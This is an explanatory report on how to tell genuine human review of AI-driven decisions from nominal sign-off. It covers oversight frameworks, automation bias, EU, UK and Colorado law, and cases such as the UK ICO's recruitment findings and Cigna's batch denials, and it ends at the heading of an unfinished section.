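# Telling genuine human oversight of AI decisions from nominal sign-off

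## What is a human sign-off, and when is it only nominal?

A human sign-off is a person's recorded approval of an AI system's recommendation, such as a name and time beside a score or a click on a button marked "approve". Employers, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use sign-offs for consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as decisions about a job, loan, benefit or treatment. Many laws treat such a decision differently once a human has reviewed it. Some sign-offs follow a meaningful human review, by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result and who uses them. Others are nominal, meaning that the approval is on file but never had a real chance of changing the decision.

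Suppose a recruiter has to process 400 job applications in an eight-hour shift. An AI system has already scored each one and recommended an interview or a rejection. Even without breaks, she has only 72 seconds per application. At the end of the shift, the company has 400 sign-offs in her name. What evidence would show whether she made any of the decisions herself?

An average of 72 seconds per application is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter's review was genuine. Suppose 350 of the applications are easy (the job needs a nursing licence, say, and the applicant has none) and take 20 seconds each. That leaves more than seven minutes for each of the other 50, which is enough to read a CV properly. But the average over the shift would be the same if she had clicked through all 400 before lunch. Other reviewers have far less time. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but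 Not in Control?*, cites a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner doubts that guards get much longer to weigh the output of an automated system. To judge the recruiter's review, it would help more to know whether she opened the applications and whether her decision would have stood if she had disagreed with the score.

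### Where the human stands

People who design these systems usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as the recruiter does. A human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop reviews results in aggregate, such as a monthly table of who got interviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks case-by-case approval as the strongest control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. The book recommends layering the arrangements by stakes, keeping individual approval for high-value cases and vulnerable people. When an AI agent plans and acts across a long task, a person cannot approve every action.

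In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by what it causes, and argue that the spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure this. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, which they call a switch. A well-known scale of automation levels puts two designs on neighbouring steps: the computer acts if the human approves, and the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that these differ in kind. If the recruiter falls asleep at her desk, the second design still sends 400 people their answer by evening, whereas the first sends nothing.

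Timing also affects what a reviewer can correct. Someone watching in real time can still change the decision at hand, but someone who audits the logs every month can only improve later ones. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant in March and an April audit leads the company to retune the scoring, that applicant gains nothing unless somebody reopens the case. Baum and Laux also recognise an anticipatory role, in which people set limits on what the system may do before it runs and revise those limits as they see how it behaves.

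A person's position in the decision process does little to guarantee real oversight. Someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judging anything, is fully in the loop, but Baum and Laux do not count that person as an overseer. They require an overseer to be prepared by the organisation to monitor and intervene, and to be able to reduce the risks substantially. They think someone who monitors the system and can stop it may protect people better than someone who approves every decision perfunctorily.

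How much a click can change is a separate matter, and Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to pin it down. They borrow from computability theory the idea of a machine that pauses to consult an outside source, and put the human in the place of that source. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers open up different possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count. Their example is a route planner:

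- If the planner offers one route to accept or refuse, it makes no real query. They call this trivial monitoring.
- If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, it makes a single real query at the end (endpoint action).
- If it consults the driver throughout, on when to leave and where to stop, it makes many (involved interaction).

If the recruiter instead has a screen with two buttons, "approve" and "stop", she is a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, because nothing happens without her. By Chiodo and colleagues' definition, she is doing trivial monitoring. That label is a little harsh in hiring, where a halted application is itself an outcome for the applicant, and Chiodo and colleagues agree that the power to stop a machine matters for safety. Together, the two definitions show how a sign-off can be nominal, since a person can be indispensable to a process and still have almost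 no influence on its results. Chiodo and colleagues add that a design can appear to give a person more influence than it does, because a machine can be built to collect her answers and then not use them.

### Three failures that leave the same record

Suppose the AI system wrongly recommends rejecting a well-qualified applicant, and the recruiter's approval is on file. This could have happened in at least three ways.

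A reviewer can tick every box on the page and press the button without reviewing the case. Wagner calls this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation", in which people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser draw the same distinction between apparent and actual human involvement in *Strange Loops*.

A sign-off can also be nominal when the recruiter looked at the case but lacked what she needed to reach a different result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The recruiter lacks knowledge if her screen shows the score but hides the CV. She lacks causal power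 if a manager routinely restores every score she changes. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and their examples include a stop button that doesn't work.

Too little time has much the same effect. Studies that Wagner cites found that the driver of a self-driving car takes around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. A driver with three seconds' warning is legally in charge but has too little time to regain even basic control. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive from "ceremonial" review and lists overload and fluent AI output as causes that can turn even well-intentioned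 review ceremonial.

The remaining possibility is that she read the application, could have changed the result, and missed the error. Often the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite visible evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that researchers documented the problem in settings such as aviation long before today's AI, and that it is now the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions by name. They add that it is hard to prove in a given case because, for many decisions, nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

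Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a system is right nearly every time, so automation bias isn't simply laziness. A long run without bad consequences can also lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". This somewhat blurs the boundaries between the three failures. One recruiter can show all three in a single shift by reading closely at nine in the morning, hurrying at two and clicking through the last fifty at half past four.

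The three look alike in the company's files, and they also look like a success, because a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct recommendation leaves the same click. Kasneci and Kasneci make this point about whole organisations. If reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial, and no one can tell which from the approvals alone.

Only two of the three cases resemble a sham, meaning an arrangement that never happened as described, or that had no effect beyond the legal benefit it was meant to secure. In one, nobody reviewed the case. In the other, the reviewer had no information, time or authority, and so could only sign. The case of the recruiter who tried and missed the error is different, because her review took place as described and could have changed the result. Calling it a sham would be unfair to her and would misdiagnose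 the problem, which was not dishonesty about the process.

None of this helps the applicant, who has lost the same job in all three cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that measure a sincere review that catches nothing is worth no more than an empty signature. So even a perfect test for sham sign-offs would leave much of the harm in place. A harder case falls between the sincere review and the sham. If a company learns from its own checks that its diligent reviewers catch almost no errors, but still presents their signatures as a safeguard, it becomes difficult to say that those signatures had a real chance of changing anything.

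The distinction also affects who takes the blame, and organisations have an interest in getting it wrong. Chiodo and colleagues separate failures of process, such as giving a person too little power or time to react, from failures of the human, such as fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage. They warn that setups that only let a person proceed or halt may mask the process failures. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen the system.

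### What a signature is worth

A sign-off has legal value because many rules apply only when a machine decides alone. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions or attach special protections to them. Read literally, such a rule stops applying as soon as a human takes any part, however superficial. An organisation can therefore avoid the rule either with a real review, which takes skilled time and sometimes overturns the system's decisions, or by having an employee click to approve them. The click also lets the organisation point to a named employee if someone later complains. Some lawmakers have begun to address this. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that rules Colorado adopted in November 2026 presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the reviewer saw it, unless the employer shows otherwise.

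A mention of human involvement reassures customers and the public as well as regulators. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, the practice of making a product sound less harmful to the environment than it is. They object partly to the metaphor. In robotics, there is a real loop in which information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the motors. In everyday speech, a colleague kept "in the loop" hears the news but usually doesn't have to act on it. The phrase therefore suggests the control found in robotics, though the person it describes may only be kept informed. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for decision systems, whereas Baum and Laux keep the vocabulary and define it more strictly.

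*Humanwashing* advises asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence shows it. If no effect is evident, Wilson and colleagues consider humanwashing likely. This test can't support a much stronger conclusion, because a good reviewer of a good system will seldom change anything, and an organisation that has never measured its reviewers has no evidence either way. Still, the advice sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the human makes a difference.

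Courts have dealt with a similar problem in tax law for about ninety years. A taxpayer can arrange a deal that satisfies every word of a tax rule but changes nothing except the tax bill, so courts ask what else the deal changed and whether anyone had another reason to do it. We can similarly ask what a human review could change apart from the organisation's legal position. Can such tests tell genuine oversight of AI decisions from nominal sign-off, and what would regulators and AI companies have to measure to use them?

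## What do current laws count as real human review?

Laws on automated decisions use human review in two ways. Some exempt a decision if a person is involved in making it, which frees the organisation from duties such as telling applicants about the AI system or letting them contest its result. Others require the review itself. An organisation can fake a review under either kind of law, but it gains more under the first, because a convincing sign-off frees it from all of those duties.

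| Rule | Effect of human involvement | What counts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Takes the decision outside the rule | Under EU guidelines, a person with the authority and competence to change the decision considers the relevant data | Since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Takes the decision outside the rule | "Meaningful" involvement, with no full definition | Since February 2026 |
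| California privacy regulations | Takes the decision outside the rule | A person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | From January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, scope | Takes the decision outside most of the law if the output had little influence | Evidence of an independent review | From January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight is a duty | People can understand, disregard, override and stop the system | August 2026 as enacted, with a proposed delay to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring |
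| Colorado SB 26-189, review on request | Review is a duty | A trained person with authority considers primary evidence and does not default to the output | From January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

In 2026, California legislators took up another bill of the second kind, SB 947, on workplace discipline and dismissal. Colorado's law contains both kinds of rule, and its regulator has described in unusual detail what counts as evidence of a real review.

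### When a human takes the decision outside the rule

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of this applies to a decision that was not solely automated, so on a literal reading, the recruiter's 400 clicks would be enough to exempt the employer from Article 22.

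In guidelines finalised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Its example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data.

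In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the decision was the bank's. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank did not know how it worked.

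The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. Such evidence about results is harder to fake than a job description that gives the loan officer authority. But a test based on it would also flag genuine review, since even a careful loan officer will nearly always agree with an accurate score.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in a case it decided in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and told the court that employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and it had not given the drivers a hearing before deactivating their accounts. The court concluded that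 Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. The court didn't need proof that nobody in Kraków had read the files, because Uber held the evidence about its own staff and had not produced enough of it.

The UK has since written meaningful involvement into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister may specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The same reform lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations therefore have less incentive to pretend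 that a human reviewed an automated decision.

California's privacy regulations reach fewer systems. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a threshold that CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, considers a better model than Colorado's. Under the California regulations, a human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 (FPF, 2025), but the part on automated decisions starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

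### Whether regulators look at the reviewer or the results

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its AI guidance, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, to consider all the input data along with other factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. Spain's data protection authority, in its 2020 guidance, requires more than symbolic action by a competent person with authority to change the decision. The Dutch authority's guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, addresses similar points in a 2025 paper on human oversight, including whether overseers have the information and the means to intervene.

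Nearly all of these factors describe the reviewer's situation. A regulator could check most of them with a training record, an organisation chart and a look at the reviewer's screen. These checks matter because a recruiter who cannot see the CV or change the score cannot review anything. But a recruiter who passes them all can still click through all 400 applications in a morning without properly considering them.

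The UK guidance puts the most weight on the results of review. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The guidance therefore treats routine agreement only as a reason to ask for more evidence, and agreement alone doesn't seem to justify more than that.

### When the law demands the oversight

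Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

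Under these provisions, human sign-off does not exempt a system from high-risk status. But most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. A provider can build a good override button and a clear display, and the recruiter's employer can still give her only 72 seconds per application. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Unless somebody checks how those two people work, this requirement guarantees only a second signature.

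The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company has duties towards people affected by an automated system if the system "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as jobs, education, housing, lending and public benefits. The law replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, it narrows the framework to focus on transparency and disclosure.

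To be a material influence, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision ("non-de minimis", in the statute's words) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. If the recruiter's scoring system meets this test, her employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain what part the system played. It must also offer rejected applicants a way to correct their data and ask for a human review. None of these duties apply if the system does not meet the test.

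Employers therefore have a strong reason to say that the recruiter made up her own mind. The statute lets the state's attorney general answer with presumptions, and the attorney general's office did so in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which it issued in August. A rebuttable presumption is a legal starting point that stands unless the other side produces evidence against it. The notice proposed to presume material influence if a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output met three conditions:

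- It concerned the individual in question.
- The decision-maker reviewed it, or the organisation used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
- It was consistent with the outcome.

The second condition can be met even when the recruiter never sees an applicant's score. If the system removes the 300 lowest-scoring applications before she starts work, the presumption would still apply to those 300 rejections.

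The Department asked the public to choose between two standards. Both used this presumption, but they differed on how an employer could rebut it.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor in the decision |
| Role of other evidence | An output can still count even if other factors mattered more | An output may not count if other factors played a significantly larger role |
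| Examples of rebuttal evidence | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a grade average | The decision-maker analysed substantial other information that supports the outcome, with the authority and subject knowledge to decide on it |

Suppose the recruiter sees that an applicant scored 31 out of 100, then reads the CV for seven minutes and rejects the application. Under Standard 2, her employer has a good case if the CV supports the rejection and she had the authority and knowledge to judge it. But nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same result without seeing the score. Standard 1 addresses this directly with its first kind of evidence, a judgement she recorded before she saw the score.

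Standard 1 therefore tests what caused the decision, and Standard 2 tests how well the reviewer did the work. I think Standard 1 is the better test of influence, because automation bias can affect even someone who reads every page. But it would take more work to meet. The software could easily hide the score until the recruiter had entered her own view, but she would have to assess all 400 applications unaided, which the employer presumably bought the system to avoid.

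### What Colorado adopted

An interim draft in October chose Standard 2, and the Department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. As Staney quotes them, they presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. Evidence that this person had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so is also relevant. Neither of the August standards mentioned time, and its addition matters a good deal for someone with 400 applications to review in eight hours. Staney's account of the list also includes evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output, which gives employers a reason to arrange a few token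 disagreements.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else has no such evidence.

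As the example shows, rebutting the presumption depends heavily on records. If two managers spent the same afternoon on the same interviews, only the one with notes could rebut it. That is hard on the other manager, but a regulator who arrives a year later can't distinguish an undocumented review from one that never took place. Employers are badly prepared for this. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, though companies did track how fast recruiters worked.

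For the recruiter with 400 applications, a log of the time she spent on each one would be much better evidence than her average time. The employer might also have separate grounds for rebuttal in the easy cases, because the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs, and a required nursing licence is an obvious example. The employer would still need to show that the licence requirement, and not the score, decided those applications.

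A successful rebuttal means that the output was too minor for the law to apply. It does not prove that the decision was fair or that the reviewer would have caught an error. The rejected applicant then has no right under this law to a second human review, even if the first reviewer made a mistake despite being sincere and well trained.

The timing of the first notice may soften this, because employers must give it before they use a covered system, when they cannot yet know whether the evidence from each decision will rebut the presumption. A cautious employer will notify everyone, but one that is confident in its reviewers may not, and its rejected applicants may never learn that there was a score they could complain about.

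The statute also leaves out tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. An employer could therefore replace the score with an AI-written summary of each CV. A summary that omits an applicant's best job can lead to rejection just as a low score can. The August notice defined an "inference" to include any opinion or characterisation, which would seem to cover a summary that calls someone a weak fit. But the same notice confirmed that outputs from summary tools fall outside the test. Disputes may well depend on whether a tool "solely" summarised, the same word that caused the trouble in Article 22.

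### What businesses and consumer groups said

Business groups preferred Standard 2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that Standard 1 risked covering virtually any output that a decision-maker saw. CCIA had already complained in July that a "non-de minimis" threshold was significantly lower than California's. Standard 2 moves Colorado somewhat closer to California by stretching the term "de minimis", which ordinarily means too small to matter. A factor can fall short of "substantial" and still matter.

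The Chamber still had one serious objection after the Department chose its preferred standard. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the Chamber that a presumption triggered whenever the outcome matches the tool's output confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw adds that this weakens the incentive to have human review at all, and that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, not just match it.

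A presumption settles who has to produce the evidence, so it can apply even though Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. The burden falls on the employer because only the employer can know what the recruiter opened, how long she spent and whether anyone let her disagree. The Amsterdam court put Uber in much the same position. Crenshaw's objection has more force as a complaint about the work involved, since an employer with diligent reviewers must now document thousands of ordinary decisions to show that they were diligent.

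Crenshaw asked the Department to remove the condition about agreement and to make independent review, authority and subject knowledge the test. Staney's account of the adopted presumption doesn't mention a condition about agreement. If the Department removed that condition and kept the rest, the presumption covers more decisions, including those where the reviewer disagreed with the score, which is the opposite of what the Chamber wanted. The employer would then have to raise the disagreement in its own defence.

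The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments urging the Department to strengthen the rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

### Review on request

In Colorado, an applicant rejected with the help of a covered system can ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute both requires and defines. The reviewer must be trained, must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

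Only that last requirement concerns how the reviewer treats the machine's answer. It is also the hardest to prove, because a rejection looks the same on file whether the reviewer read everything or nothing before confirming it. The statutory definition does not mention time, unlike the adopted rule on rebuttal.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* added much of the remaining detail. Wherever feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management could not influence the result, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company would also have to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification.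 It would have to give the applicant reasons specific to the evidence, not a general description of how the system works.

The draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. This is a better test than a list of qualifications, because it ties the review to the applicant's complaint. In one of the draft's examples, an automated system advises a landlord against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations. The tenant has evidence that an investigation cleared them of some of those violations. Checking that the system worked properly wouldn't help, because the system never had that evidence, so the reviewer has to consider it.

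Another of the draft's examples describes a much weaker review. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and the system refuses. The reviewer confirms only that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, without substantively examining the underlying evidence. Such a review could catch a malfunction but could not help a shopper whom a working system had treated badly, and it is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

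The draft also treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes confirmation of the decision as a sign that the review wasn't.

The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, understands the output and does not default to it. Crenshaw objects that the rules on review are more prescriptive than the statute, but says the statute requires only training and authority to override the decision. The objection is stronger for details that the statute does not contain, such as the reviewer's independence from the original decision-maker.

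AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, objected in September that businesses could have as little as two months to build compliance programmes once the Department had settled the requirements. A review function needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a way to document the work. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules.

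The statute requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets employers limit the duty. Under the August draft, the company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, with specific evidence on matters such as the review's cost, the company's size, the harm to the person and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft would presume a review to be reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and its examples treat housing as such a need.

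A rejected job applicant might not benefit from that presumption. If 40 of the recruiter's rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, her employer would need 20 hours of a second person's time. That expense would be harder for a small firm to bear than a large one, so the same applicant could have a right to review at a large firm but not at a small one.

The adopted rules keep some of the draft's firmer provisions. According to Staney, a company must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in the review. A company therefore cannot have a second model check the first and a person sign off on both. The August draft contained the same ban but also allowed a review to consist of correcting the original system and running it again. These two provisions are compatible only if the person, not the corrected system,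 makes the final judgement.

### Who can enforce the Colorado rules

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reports that, as of 3 December 2026, the Department had adopted the rules but they were not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and it gives applicants no new right to sue. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That requirement expires in 2030.

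A federal court order has also put enforcement on hold. The AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, and the United States joined the case on xAI's side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) dates from 27 April, before the new statute existed, but it covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The parties jointly requested the order, so it does not decide whether the law is valid. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December.

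The order bars the attorney general from beginning an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, even after that period ends. If a company fakes its reviews in January 2027, while the motion is still pending, the order would therefore protect it from a later case about those reviews.

Once enforcement begins, the attorney general will have few people to enforce the act. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the Department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw reports that the Department wrote in a cover letter to the October draft that the attorney general would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". That statement is not part of the rules and, as Crenshaw complains, does not bind later enforcement decisions.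 A company that decides for itself that its reviewers have rebutted the presumption is therefore unlikely to have to show anyone the evidence, at least at first.

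## How often do people approve AI decisions without reviewing them?

No one knows the overall rate, because the organisations that use these systems rarely publish the logs that would show it. Outsiders know of only a handful of cases, and two of the best documented don't involve AI. These cases came to light through a regulator's interviews, leaked documents, testimony and some academic research.

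| Setting | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| UK recruitment, 2025–26 | No rate, but "many" of over 30 employers likely had no meaningful review | Voluntary talks with the regulator |
| Cigna, US health insurer, 2022 | 1.2 seconds per denial on average | Internal documents that reporters saw |
| Polish job centres, 2014–19 | Clerks changed under 4% of profiles | Academic research |
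| Spanish police, since 2007 | Officers accepted about 95% of risk scores | A 2014 study and later remarks by officials |
| Israeli army, from 2023 | About 20 seconds per target | An unnamed officer's testimony |
| US foreclosures, to 2010 | About 10,000 documents a month from one signer | Sworn testimony |
| Utah judges | Median of three minutes per warrant application | Logs of the court's electronic system |

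Each of these figures could have an innocent explanation. The system may usually be right, the cases may be simple, or someone may have done the real review earlier.

### UK employers who believed that they were deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) talked to more than 30 employers about automation in hiring. It published its findings and draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires for such decisions.

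The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Most of the employers had told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. In the chapter's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

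A glance can be enough if a candidate rated red lacks a licence that the job requires, and the ICO accepts that some employers filter on specific criteria fixed in advance. A glance is much less likely to be enough for the "fit" scores that the ICO describes, which rate people on qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness, because nobody can confirm such a judgement without reading the candidate's answers.

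The study also weakens the most charitable explanation for the recruiter's 72-second average, which is that she hurries through the easy applications to leave time for the difficult ones. Her timings would look the same if she read only the highest-scoring applications properly, in which case nobody would have reviewed the rejections. Her employer could find out which is happening by comparing the time she spent on each application with its score.

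The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers had this problem. They volunteered for the exercise, which was not an audit, and the ICO's *Key findings* says it did not cover outcomes for candidates. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more confident in it than most, so the problem is probably more common elsewhere, but the study can't show that.

Organisations' own accounts are far more positive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covered all kinds of AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the hiring study. The assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making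 in 2024, and infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference looks doubtful, because the employers in the hiring study also said that humans were involved, and the regulator mostly didn't believe them.

The ICO now expects employers either to give every candidate a meaningful review, including those with low scores, or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

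### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents and interviews with former employees, that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, a simple matching tool much cruder than today's AI, compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it and flagged the mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

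The number of cases would rule out a proper review even if the 1.2-second average were wrong. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 cases for one medical director in the first two months of 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these were denials. Two months contain roughly 330 working hours, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds per case on average.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each one by hand would be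 an "administrative hassle".

Muney's defence is in effect that the review happened earlier, when Cigna drew up the list. But many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors can write a sensible general rule about which tests suit which illnesses, but whoever wrote the list knew nothing about the patient.

The matching could still have been right nearly every time. A low rate of appeals would be weak evidence of that, because Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal, and former employees said that many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than fight. One patient fought the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary.

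Cigna members then sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Since January 2025, California law has also required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

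### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

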